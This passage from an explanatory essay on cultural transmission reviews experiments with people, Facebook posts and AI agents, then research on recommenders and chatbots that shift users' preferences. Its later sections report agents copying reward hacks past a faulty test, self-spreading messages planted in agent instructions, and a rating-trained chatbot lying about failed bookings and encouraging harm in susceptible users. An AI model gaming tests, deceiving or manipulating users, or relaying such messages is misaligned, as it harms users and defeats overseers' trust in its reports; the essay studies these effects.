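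A better method is to list the cases before looking at how they turned out. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler (2003) did this with 83 communes in the nineteenth-century United States. Religious communes that demanded more of their members, such as limits on food, dress or contact with outsiders, tended to last longer, but in secular communes the demands made no clear difference. This is stronger evidence than a single striking case, but it doesn't show that the demands made members want to stay. Strict communes may have attracted more committed people, or members who had given up their property may have had nowhere else to go.

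## Experiments in which people and AI systems pass ideas along

Experimenters choose what people will pass on before anyone knows what will survive, so they don't have to rely on memorable cases. Their usual method is the transmission chain, a laboratory version of the game of telephone that goes back to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in 1932. One person reads a short story and retells it. The next person receives only that retelling and produces another, and so on. The experimenter counts how many details of the original remain at each step.

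Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, put 1,080 people into chains of three to test whether negative, threatening or disgusting content helps a story survive retelling. Each story came in two versions that differed in one detail. In one story, about an outbreak at a hospital, the disease came either from faeces in the toilets or from people touching one another. Coders checked every retelling for about ten facts, such as the name of the hospital and the number of cases. More of the story survived when the detail was negative or threatening. Disgust made no difference, even though disgusting stories had done better in earlier chain experiments.

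The preference for bad news is the most consistent finding. In *The sky is falling*, Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues passed a story about a flight to Australia along 92 chains of four people. Negative events, such as sitting next to a man with a nasty cold, were more likely to survive retelling than positive ones, such as a move to business class. Later retellings were also more likely to give a bad outcome to ambiguous events, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, which could be help or robbery. The researchers made some participants anxious (with videos, according to Cognition and Culture's *The sky is falling*), but anxious people did not pass on more bad news than calm ones.

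Social content, such as a student's affair with a professor, tends to survive better than facts about the weather. Gossip seems to have little further advantage, since *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* found that it did no better than ordinary social detail. Stubbersfield, Dean and colleagues (2019), in *Social transmission favours the ‘morally good’ over the ‘merely arousing’*, found that morally good content had an advantage but moral content in general did not.

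All these chains measure what people remember and write down when asked to retell a story, but outside the laboratory people can keep quiet. Acerbi therefore showed the same stories to another 1,200 people and asked whether they would share them online. They said yes about 27% of the time if sharing was anonymous and 18% if their friends would see. Negative stories still had an advantage, but threatening ones no longer did. In an earlier experiment he describes, social information did better only when people had to remember and retell it, not when they chose what to read or pass on. If a preference-changing idea made people want to spread it, the effect would appear mainly in whether they chose to speak, and the standard chain doesn't give them that choice.

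### Rebuilding instead of copying

Someone who hears a joke with a muddled punchline may well tell it properly, because she can see how it ought to end. The joke then stays the same for years even though nobody copies it faithfully. The anthropologist Dan Sperber built cultural attraction theory on observations like this. People rebuild an idea from the parts they noticed, using what they already know and expect. If their changes tend to go in the same direction, different versions end up close to one stable form, called an attractor. In 2014, Sperber, Nicolas Claidière and Thom Scott-Phillips argued that culture evolves by selection only under certain conditions.

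The biologist George Price's equation separates the two processes. In Daniel Nettle's essay *What is cultural evolution like?*, it reads, in words:

total change in a trait = change due to selection + change due to average transformation

Suppose two people tell a ghost story, one with two frightening moments and the other with four, so the average is three. If one person hears the milder version, three people hear the scarier one, and all of them repeat what they heard exactly, selection raises the average to 3.5. If each version instead has the same number of listeners, and they add half a frightening moment on average, transformation raises the average to 3.5 even though the scarier version has no advantage.

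Nettle points out that selection cannot occur in a transmission chain, because each participant learns the story from only one person and passes it to only one person. All the changes come from people reshaping what they heard. Given that chains alone can turn random sounds into regular rhythms, he asks how much selection adds in real life.

Several results support the idea of attraction. When retellers turn a helpful man into a thief, they add something the story did not contain. *Many Mickles Make a Muckle* found that gender stereotypes accumulated as information passed down chains, though by the end the stereotyped pairings did not outnumber the others. According to the University of Warwick, Thomas Hills and his colleagues gave balanced news articles to the first person in each chain of eight. The messages grew more alarming as they passed down the chain, and showing people neutral facts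 again did not calm them.

Some of the drift may come from how people record their answers rather than from culture. In *Biases in cultural transmission of information about a minimal ingroup*, people passed on percentages describing a group's traits by marking them on a line, and the numbers fell with each generation. The researchers then asked other people to mark percentages on the same line, without describing a group or passing the numbers on. Those people also marked the smaller numbers too low, by as much as 6.5 points. Without this second test, a reader might have concluded that people preferred modest claims.

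Attraction theory seriously challenges the claim that an idea spreads because it changes preferences. Fasting, for example, may keep reappearing in different religions because human minds easily arrive at it. But people also rebuild ideas using tastes and values they have learned. A convert to vegetarianism who retells her grandmother's stew recipe will probably leave out the beef. An idea that changes preferences can therefore create its own attractor, at least among the people who hold it. Testing this requires people whose values have recently changed, and researchers running the standard chain experiments did not look for them.

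The chains also can't show that attraction matters more than selection in real life, because they exclude selection. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* defends these simple designs as a way to isolate one variable, but accepts that people usually learn from several others, often more than once. To observe selection, researchers need a setting where some versions can be copied far more than others.

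### Messages that ask for copies

Before Facebook had a "share" button, users who liked a friend's post had to copy and paste it to share it. In *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014) traced 4,087 of these posts, which users had posted more than 460 million times, counting all versions. One began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and asked people who agreed to post it as their status for the rest of the day. Users made more than 470,000 exact copies of one version of this post.

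About 11% of the copies of this post contained a new change. At that rate, the text has about a 31% chance of surviving ten copyings unchanged. Mutation rates above 50% were rare and occurred mainly in posts that asked for changes, such as one that invited mothers to add their children's birth weights. The mutation rate made no clear difference to how widely a post spread.

A few versions of each post became very popular, while most had hardly any copies. Adamic and colleagues could reproduce this pattern without selection, using a model in which every copy has the same chance of producing another. In the model, versions that happen to get ahead early tend to stay ahead. It fitted most of the posts well, so a version's popularity is weak evidence that its wording helped it spread.

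Certain phrases seemed to help posts get copied. Among versions of the same post, those containing "please post this as" had about 2.6 times as many copies on average as those without it, and for "paste if you agree" the figure was 2.8. In another formula, the writer predicted that most readers wouldn't copy the post but that a better sort of person would. Versions with this formula averaged 11 copies, compared with seven overall. In 102 of the 144 posts where it appeared, the user who added it had used it before in another post or had a friend who had, so the formula may have been spreading from post to post.

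The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "copy" and "repost", so these figures compare different ways of asking, without a comparison to posts that don't ask. The phrases were also not randomly assigned, and users with many friends, for example, may have favoured particular wordings. An experiment could test the effect of asking by giving randomly chosen users the same post with and without the request.

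Two of the posts were old-fashioned chain letters. One threatened readers with a night-time visit from a murdered girl if they failed to pass it on, and the other also promised a kiss or a date to those who did. In October 2011 somebody pasted the two together, and users copied the result more than 300 times, with some trying to tidy up the join. Like the threat of hell fire, these letters work on fears and hopes that people already have, so a teenager can copy one without wanting chain letters to spread.

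The health care post also changed to suit its readers. Adamic and colleagues scored users' political leanings from −2 for very liberal to 2 for very conservative. The people who posted the health care version averaged −0.87, while those who posted one attacking "Obamacare" averaged 0.96. A version about not being able to afford beer fell in between. Somebody rewrote the post for conservatives, and it reached them that way rather than by changing their politics.

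### Language models as retellers

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) replaced the people with ChatGPT. They gave it stories from five earlier experiments, asked for a shorter version, then fed each summary back with the same request. ChatGPT kept the same kinds of content as people had: negative, threatening and social details, gender stereotypes, and biological oddities such as chin hairs that turn into spiders. It also usually turned ambiguous events into negative ones.

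The program had no evolved fear of danger. Acerbi and Stubbersfield think it picked up these tendencies from its training text, much of which people had written and passed on because of their own tendencies. If a program can favour threats because of what it has read, then people in the human chains who favour them need not have any particular feelings about them either. The program differed from people in some ways, such as favouring gossip more strongly. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* reports another difference in its title.

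Most of the change in those chains came at the first step, which suggests that repetition hardly matters. Longer chains show that it can. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran 1,800 chains of 50 steps with six models. Some chains had to rephrase a text, some to take inspiration from it, and others to continue it. The researchers then measured how far a property of the final text depended on the same property of the original, using a straight line:

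final value = I + s × initial value

If s lies between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to an attractor at I/(1 − s), whatever the starting text, with strength 1 − |s|. As an invented example for length, suppose I is 400 characters and s is 0.2, which puts the attractor at 500 characters. A text of 2,000 characters then shrinks to 800 after 50 steps and to 560 after 100.

Rude or disrespectful language disappeared quickly in most chains. Attractors were strongest when the models had the most freedom, as in continuing a text, and weakest when they had to rephrase it. In one comparison, a model produced less toxic text than another at the first step but much more after nine. Training a base model to follow instructions also moved some of the attractors. The companies that train chatbots may therefore influence how text changes over repeated rewriting, even if they test only single replies.

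Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, put language models in groups, usually of 24. In each round, two models separately picked a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each model could see a record of its own last five rounds, but its instructions did not mention a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round.

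Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual models had no preference. In one test with the letters Q and M, a model with no history chose M 51% of the time. By its third round it chose M about 56% of the time, because its response to the same pattern of successes and failures depended slightly on the letters involved. Such small differences could then lead the whole group to settle on M, an effect that testing one model at a time would have missed.

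Ashery and colleagues also added models that always used the losing letter. To overturn an established convention, these models had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter. In similar experiments with people, the figure was about 25%. But the models' goal of scoring points by matching did not change, and they learned only which letter would achieve it.

### Ideas designed to spread between AI agents

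Some experiments came closer to testing a change of goals. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an AI agent to pass them on to other agents. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as reading and writing files, to carry out a task. They asked a language model to write and rewrite messages containing such ideas, and kept the versions that spread best. The messages' topics included a love of whales, the rights of AI systems, and the dominance of one country or of AI.

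In one set-up, agents met in pairs and exchanged messages. Each agent then lost all memory of the conversation and kept only its files, one of which became part of its instructions when it started again. The researchers separately checked whether an agent's files would probably lead it to pass something on and asked it questions meant to reveal its stance. For instance, an agent carrying the idea of AI rights might be asked to advise someone who was about to shut down old AI systems.

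Some messages kept both their content and their ability to spread for ten steps, but others spread just as well while the original ideology faded. For example, a message about America's technological dominance turned into one about the computer system the agents were running on. The versions that lasted best often included an instruction to copy the text word for word. Attraction theory would predict this, because agents that copy a text exactly don't rebuild it.

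Agents were also more likely to pass the message on if they had stored it in their own instructions. In trials with messages that asked for a particular action, such as creating a file with an advertisement, 88% of the agents that took up the message stored it there. They passed it on 55% of the time when they next met another agent. Agents that had saved it in some other file passed it on only 17% of the time, mostly because they never brought it up. This is some of the most direct evidence that an idea spreads better once it becomes part of what its holder is trying to do, but it isn't conclusive. The agents chose where to put the message, and those that put it elsewhere may have saved a weaker version.

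The researchers regard the danger as real but limited for now. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and some models resisted them completely. A short warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all spread. Agents with other work to do often forgot to pass the message on. On a simulated social network for AI agents, a post sometimes persuaded the first agent that read it, but that agent's reposts never spread the idea further.

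### Cheating that spreads between agents

The largest of these studies, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), examined whether AI agents learn to cheat from one another. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Nobody in the study designed an idea to spread. Vaid recorded his plans and predictions in advance, then ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

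Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions told agents not to change the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could respond honestly by submitting correct code and failing, or by reporting the faulty test. It could also cheat, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that test's input.

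Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents into teams of four or 16 that shared a record of the code teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether it was accepted. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

In the first round, before there was anything to copy, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The table shows how gpt-5.6-luna behaved in several later experiments. Their set-ups differ slightly, so small differences between their results don't mean much.

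| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| An empty record and the sentence about acceptance | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

Vaid offers two explanations, and the table supports both. Agents may treat the label as permission, since the sentence about acceptance led many to cheat even without an example. Agents may also learn from the cheat how to pass a test that honest code always fails, which would explain why some copied it even after a reviewer had rejected it. Where Vaid checked, every agent that cheated had written its own code for the trick instead of just pasting it.

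Other models reacted differently. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another team's study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than an OpenAI model did, so this ranking may not hold elsewhere.

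To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. He planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest code. Cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Most of those cheating neighbours had not been assigned to cheat, so this comparison is weaker evidence of influence than the comparisons in the team experiments. Some agents may have cheated for other reasons, since Vaid found that seeing honest teammates fail also led some agents to cheat.

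When the planted honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating reached 12% instead of 30%. In teams, a warning worked much better before the cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82% if the record already showed it as accepted. Praise from the cheater made no difference, so cheating spread much like the trendy jacket in the 2024 model by Enquist and colleagues, which spreads when people see somebody wear it, even if nobody recommends it.

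The closest thing to a lasting change of disposition appeared when agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The effect almost vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, at 39% compared with 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. The models never changed, so whatever the agents had picked up was in the text of the conversation.

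The agents may have acquired a belief about the rules rather than a new preference for cheating. An agent that sees a cheat accepted can reasonably conclude that the graders don't mind. Vaid found some support for this in a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, by measuring a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes being told that cheating is allowed from working alone. Seeing an accepted cheat moved the model's activity about halfway from the working-alone pattern to the permission pattern.

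The note about the audit is a rough version of the test for the man who fasts because he fears hell, since it corrects the belief that cheating is acceptable. Cheating fell from 96% to 68%, so some of it probably depended on that belief. The remaining cheating could reflect a changed preference, but it could equally have happened because the agents now knew how to pass the test. Running the new problem again after such a correction would help separate these explanations, because the old trick would no longer give the answer.

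### Measuring wants as well as memories

Apart from the probing questions in *Mind Viruses*, these experiments mostly record what participants kept, copied or did, and seldom check whether passing something on changed what they want. *A psycholinguistic study of intergroup bias and its cultural propagation* had people pass on evaluations of their own group and another, but even this study measured how positive the descriptions were, and a person can describe a group kindly without liking it any better.

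A better experiment could use a text about mending clothes. Before reading, participants would choose between a voucher for new clothes and one for sewing supplies, and say how they would like to spend a free evening. One group would then read how to darn a sock and what it saves. Another would read the same facts, along with passages meant to make them admire people who mend. A third would read about something else. A week later, all participants would face the same choices again and take a memory test.

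Each participant could then write to up to five strangers about anything they had read, without being paid. Those strangers would go through the same steps. Because some people would reach five readers and others none, selection could act on the ideas, and the researchers could use Price's equation to separate its effect from the changes people make in retelling.

Even if the people whose choices shifted most also wrote to the most strangers, this would not prove that the shift caused the writing, because sociable people might be more likely to do both. The researchers would therefore give a random half of the readers a reply that accepted all the facts but argued that mending is not admirable. If this half remembered as much as the other half but cared less about mending and wrote to fewer people, the change in preference would be the most likely reason they wrote to fewer people.

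The same test would be easier with AI agents, because researchers can start the same agent twice from an identical state. They could put an idea into one copy's instructions and the same words into the other's ordinary notes, then delete the conversation that introduced it. They could then ask both copies about unrelated subjects to see whether the idea had changed how each makes choices, and introduce them to new agents to see which one passed it on. Unlike the agents in *Mind Viruses*, neither copy would have chosen where to keep the idea.

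## Why a system trained on users' reactions may gain by changing the users

Researchers decide who hears which idea in transmission experiments, but software decides this on a recommendation feed. Developers tune that software to get more clicks, viewing time or return visits. It can get more clicks from a user by better predicting what she likes or by changing what she likes, even if no developer intends that change.

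Suppose a feed can show a user two kinds of video. Cookery videos (content A) get 0.6 units of engagement in every session. Videos about repairing old watches (content B) get only 0.3 in the first session because they bore her, but they give her a taste for watches and get 0.8 in every later session.

| Sessions | Total from A | Total from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
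| 30 | 18.0 | 23.5 |

After n sessions, B leads A by 0.2n − 0.5, which is positive from the third session onwards. Software that maximises engagement over two sessions should therefore show her cookery, and software that maximises it over three or more should teach her to like watches. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning often discount later engagement. If the value of engagement is multiplied by a fixed factor for each session of delay, B still yields more total value in the long run whenever that factor is above 0.6.

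Software that maximises engagement one session at a time has no such incentive. It shows cookery because 0.6 is higher than 0.3. It will show videos about watches to somebody who already loves them, but it gains nothing by making somebody love them, because the reward comes in a later session that its score leaves out.

Selection among versions can bring the incentive back. Suppose a company runs 20 versions of this one-session software that differ slightly by accident, and one of them mistakenly shows watch videos to newcomers. After a month, the company keeps the version whose users came back and watched the most. This is the faulty version, which has earned 23.5 units per user over 30 sessions, while the others have earned 18. The company copies it, makes small changes to the copies and selects again. The company's selection process rewards changing users' tastes, even though none of the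 programs has an objective that does.

### Selection among short-sighted programs

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this possibility in simulations. They call an incentive "hidden" if a program behaves as though it were absent, and "revealed" if a change in the training method makes the program act on it. In one test, a program repeatedly plays a game against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round but raises it by a full point in the next. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that never does averages −0.5. But a program rewarded only for the current round should never cooperate.

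Programs trained in the ordinary way almost never cooperated. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Many programs then cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement.

This happened even when the replacement came after every round, so a long-term comparison can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a program that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round and is benefiting from that. Similarly, a version of a feed that has shown videos about watches for a month could do well today because its users already love watches. A company could therefore end up choosing the version that changed its users even if it looked at only one day's figures.

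As a remedy, the researchers moved the programs between copies of the game after every round, so that the benefit of cooperating went to a different program. Cooperation then fell to nearly its original level in most cases, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The equivalent for a feed would be to give each version a different set of users every day.

The remedy failed in a more elaborate simulation of a news service, in which programs were trained to predict clicks. Each article at the top of the page raised the reader's interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw visited more often. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in programs that were more than 60% accurate. Krueger and colleagues had built the readers to be impressionable,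 so the result is evidence about training methods, not about how impressionable real readers are.

### Polarising users to get later clicks

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give a formal account of how a recommender can gain by changing users' opinions. In their causal diagram, a recommendation affects the user's opinions, which affect her later clicks, which affect the system's reward. If the system can get more reward by influencing her opinions, it can learn to do so, which they call "user tampering".

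They say that a system exploits user tampering if it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations didn't change preferences. In the example of the two kinds of video, software that plans over three sessions meets this definition, because it would show cookery if videos about watches never changed anyone's taste.

Kasirzadeh and Evans then trained a recommender on five simulated users, who each received 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. The most left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on field research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, but greatly simplified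 the findings.

With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, and spent the second half showing them left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It recommended centrist articles to the centrist, whom it could not polarise. It used the same strategy with new users who were not in the training.

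The recommender could gain about four clicks over 30 articles by changing the opinions of the strongest left-winger. If her opinions stayed the same, 30 left-wing articles would get about 12 clicks. If ten right-wing articles raised her click rate to the maximum, those ten would get about one click and the next 20 would get about 15, for a total of about 16.

Tampering gained the recommender little. A simple rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever source had done best, did about as well. It also polarised users a little, but only as a side effect. This suggests that a company might be able to avoid tampering without losing much. But when Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training, it kept producing the tampering strategy, so training may not find an alternative that avoids tampering even when one exists.

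### Estimating the change before release

If some recommenders change users more than others, a company would want to know how much its own does before releasing it. To estimate this, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, train a model on records of what a recommender offered users and what they chose, so that it learns to infer the preferences behind those choices. The model can then simulate how the same users' preferences would develop under a different recommender.

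A company also needs a standard for judging the change. Carroll and colleagues use two. The first is how much users would have valued the recommended items if they had kept their starting preferences. The second is how much they would have valued those items with the preferences they would have developed on a feed of random items. They call the change in preferences on a random feed "natural", though they admit that such a feed is only a rough substitute for life without a recommender. The table shows the average scores of three recommenders in their simulation.

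| Recommender | Engagement, by users' preferences at the time | Value by starting preferences | Value by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Looks further ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks further ahead, with a penalty for changing preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning further ahead raised engagement by 31%, but users were no better off as judged by their starting preferences. The one-step recommender moved users in the same direction, though less far, so software can change people without having any incentive to do so. The penalty greatly reduced the change but lowered engagement by about 30%, a loss the paper calls slight but few companies would consider small.

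These figures somewhat overstate the penalty's benefit, because the penalised recommender was trained directly to do well on the same measures. The researchers also included tastes in the simulation that made users easier to predict, so that a recommender could gain by shifting users towards them. When they scored the recommenders with their learned model instead of the simulated users' true preferences, the ranking stayed the same, but the unpenalised recommender looked better than it was. They used no data from real users, though the method needs only the kind of records that companies already keep.

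*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes caps instead of a penalty, one on the size of any single shift in a person's preferences and one on the total shift over a period. The second cap would catch gradual change that the yearly alarm in *Memetic Capture* could miss. Both caps apply to shifts from a baseline, so somebody still has to decide how the person would have developed otherwise.

Users who know they are being influenced can also limit unwanted changes in their opinions by consuming less of what the system recommends, as Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) show mathematically in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*. In the example of the two kinds of video, if the user cut back so much that videos about watches earned only 0.5 after the first session, those videos would never catch up with the cookery videos. But she would have to notice the change and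 object to it, and someone who has come to love watches may see no reason to cut back.

### Which preferences the system should serve

A penalty for changing preferences assumes that designers know which preferences to protect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how hard it is to choose, using the example of Bob, who does not want a recommender to show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first such recommendation scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third step on.

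They prove a more general result for simple cases in which a user can change permanently from one set of preferences to another. If the system's average reward after the change is higher than the best average it could get without the change, a system that looks far enough ahead will do best by changing the user. The watch videos meet this condition because 0.8 is more than 0.6.

Making a system plan less far ahead removes this incentive but leaves others, such as the incentive to show clickbait. Clickbait gets clicks immediately, but disappointed users later stop trusting the service. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid this problem. Designers therefore can't rely on either a short or a long planning horizon to keep a system from influencing people badly.

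The paper compares eight objectives, which differ in the preferences they use to score the system. The table summarises the main trouble with each.

| Preferences used for scoring | Main trouble |
|---|---|
| Those Bob has at each moment | It pays to convert him, because he later approves |
| Those he has at the end | It pays to convert him even in a single step, because only the converted Bob's opinion counts |
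| Those he had at the start | If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it pays to keep him one |
| Those he would have had without the system | The system can't help him improve on them, and may still push him away from them |
| Those he has at each moment, provided he develops just as he would have without the system | In most of the paper's examples, the system can only do nothing |
| Those he has now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays |
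| One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it may still change him |
| Every set he could come to have, none of which may rate the system worse than doing nothing | In Bob's case, the system can only do nothing |

Serving a man's starting preferences can change them. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant faithful to his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even after he came to dislike it.

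The mathematics can't determine which influence is acceptable, because the same numbers would fit a man who hates his first few runs and then loves running. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a very cautious system or judge for themselves which changes are good. Their results are proofs and small invented examples, which show what an objective rewards but not how often real systems act on that incentive.

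*MONA* (2025) offers a way to put that judgement into training. The system plans only one step ahead, but its reward includes an overseer's opinion of how useful that step will be later. An overseer could approve of a video about watches because the hobby might do the user good, and any later engagement would not add to the reward for showing it. This should remove the incentive in the two-video example if the overseer judges well. But if the company then chose among several such systems by how long users stayed, the incentive could return, as it did for Krueger and colleagues' programs.

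### Training a chatbot on simulated users' ratings

Chatbots can raise the same problem when developers train them on users' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained chatbot, on ratings from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. One language model wrote about 128,000 opening situations. The chatbot replied, and another language model played the user and judged the replies. The researchers then trained the chatbot towards replies the simulated users liked and away from those they disliked, and repeated the process.

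The chatbot soon learned harmful behaviour in all four settings. It encouraged users who told it about a temptation such as drug use or theft. When a flight booking failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the dangers. It also agreed with users' political views, however extreme.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy setting with only 2% of users rewarding them. The opening situations described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. The trained chatbot encouraged harmful habits in the susceptible 2% and gave the others sensible advice. It also learned to tell the groups apart when the descriptions didn't say outright that anyone was gullible.

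A small minority is enough because the chatbot doesn't have to treat everyone alike. If it encouraged every user to relapse, bad ratings from the 98% would far outweigh good ones from the 2%. If it encourages only the 2%, it gets their good ratings and loses none from the rest. The harm would barely show up in an average over all users.

The researchers mixed in examples from standard safety training, one of two main remedies they tried. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour fell only a little, though the chatbot did better on general safety tests. Developers who relied on those tests would have wrongly thought they had fixed the problem.

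Second, they had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in some settings, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began talking users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The filter often missed this subtler behaviour.

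Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often detected no change in the trained chatbots, and they showed no difference when only 2% of users were susceptible. Models from a different family, Gemma-2, also learned harmful behaviour, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the original chatbot had.

Most of this behaviour exploited desires that users already had. The user in the therapy setting longed for the drug, and the traveller wanted a ticket. The setting with undecided users was closest to the watch videos. If the chatbot persuaded a user to try something harmful, the simulation gave her a good experience, and she then rated the chatbot more highly. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic. Their conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges, because training over longer ones was unstable. The experiment is therefore strong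 evidence that training on ratings can teach a chatbot to exploit susceptible people, but much weaker evidence that it would teach one to change their preferences for a later gain.

### Training on the ratings of real users

Developers have since published results from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot to attract more "Love" reactions, which rose by up to 28% when the model went into service. Under the strongest training, the chatbot also said a stylised "Bye!" in 2.8% of its turns, four times as often as before. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes other chatbots in public use, suggests a reason. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, while exchanging thanks and good wishes. Training on these ratings can therefore reward friendly farewells that did not cause them.

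The *CharacterFlywheel* team also found that their models of users' reactions favoured long answers over useful questions. They stopped training chatbots directly on these models and used them only to help rank candidate replies. This is probably safer, but the same flawed models still influence which replies are selected.

OpenAI had a related problem with GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that an update on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said this had weakened its main reward signal.

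Selection among versions also played a part. Some testers thought the new model seemed slightly off. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI released it anyway after users rated it well in A/B tests, which compare versions on different groups of users. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help against flattery that people come to regret, as longer planning helps against clickbait. But it would also reward a change in users that left them permanently more satisfied, including one like Bob's.

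Two later papers suggest that the problem is not limited to one faulty update. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if people who compare replies tend to favour agreement, a model trained on their choices learns to favour it too, and further training strengthens the tendency. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them. A scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies did not reliably give lower scores to potentially disempowering ones. The paper notes that some people may want to defer to a chatbot, which would again be a want they already had.

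These studies of real users show that training on reactions can produce behaviour that developers didn't want, but not that the training changed what users wanted. Testing that would take a trial like the year-long one suggested for AI companions, but comparing what users want before and after using differently trained systems.

### When a system's gain is also an idea's gain

A recommender or chatbot trained in these ways favours whatever raises its own score, whether that is clicks, accurate predictions or good ratings. This can easily differ from what wins or keeps holders for an idea. The two coincide in the case of the watch videos, because the feed scores higher with people who love watches, and showing watch videos makes more people love them.

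| What happens | System's score | What the idea gains |
|---|---|---|
| A user comes to love watches and watches more videos | Rises | A new holder |
| A user comes to love watches and spends her evenings repairing them offline | Falls | A new holder |
| Right-wing articles make a left-wing user more left-wing | Rises later | Right-wing ideas gain exposure but no holder, while left-wing ideas keep a firmer one |
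| Users who dislike a topic leave, and the rest are easier to predict | Rises | A larger share of users, but no new holders |
| A chatbot hides a failed booking | Rises | Nothing, because no idea spreads |

The second row is a problem for any idea that involves putting down one's phone. A movement for screen-free Sundays might spread quickly among neighbours and make its members much happier, but a feed that maximises viewing time would gain nothing by promoting it. The feed would favour versions of the movement that brought members back to film their Sundays and watch other people's.

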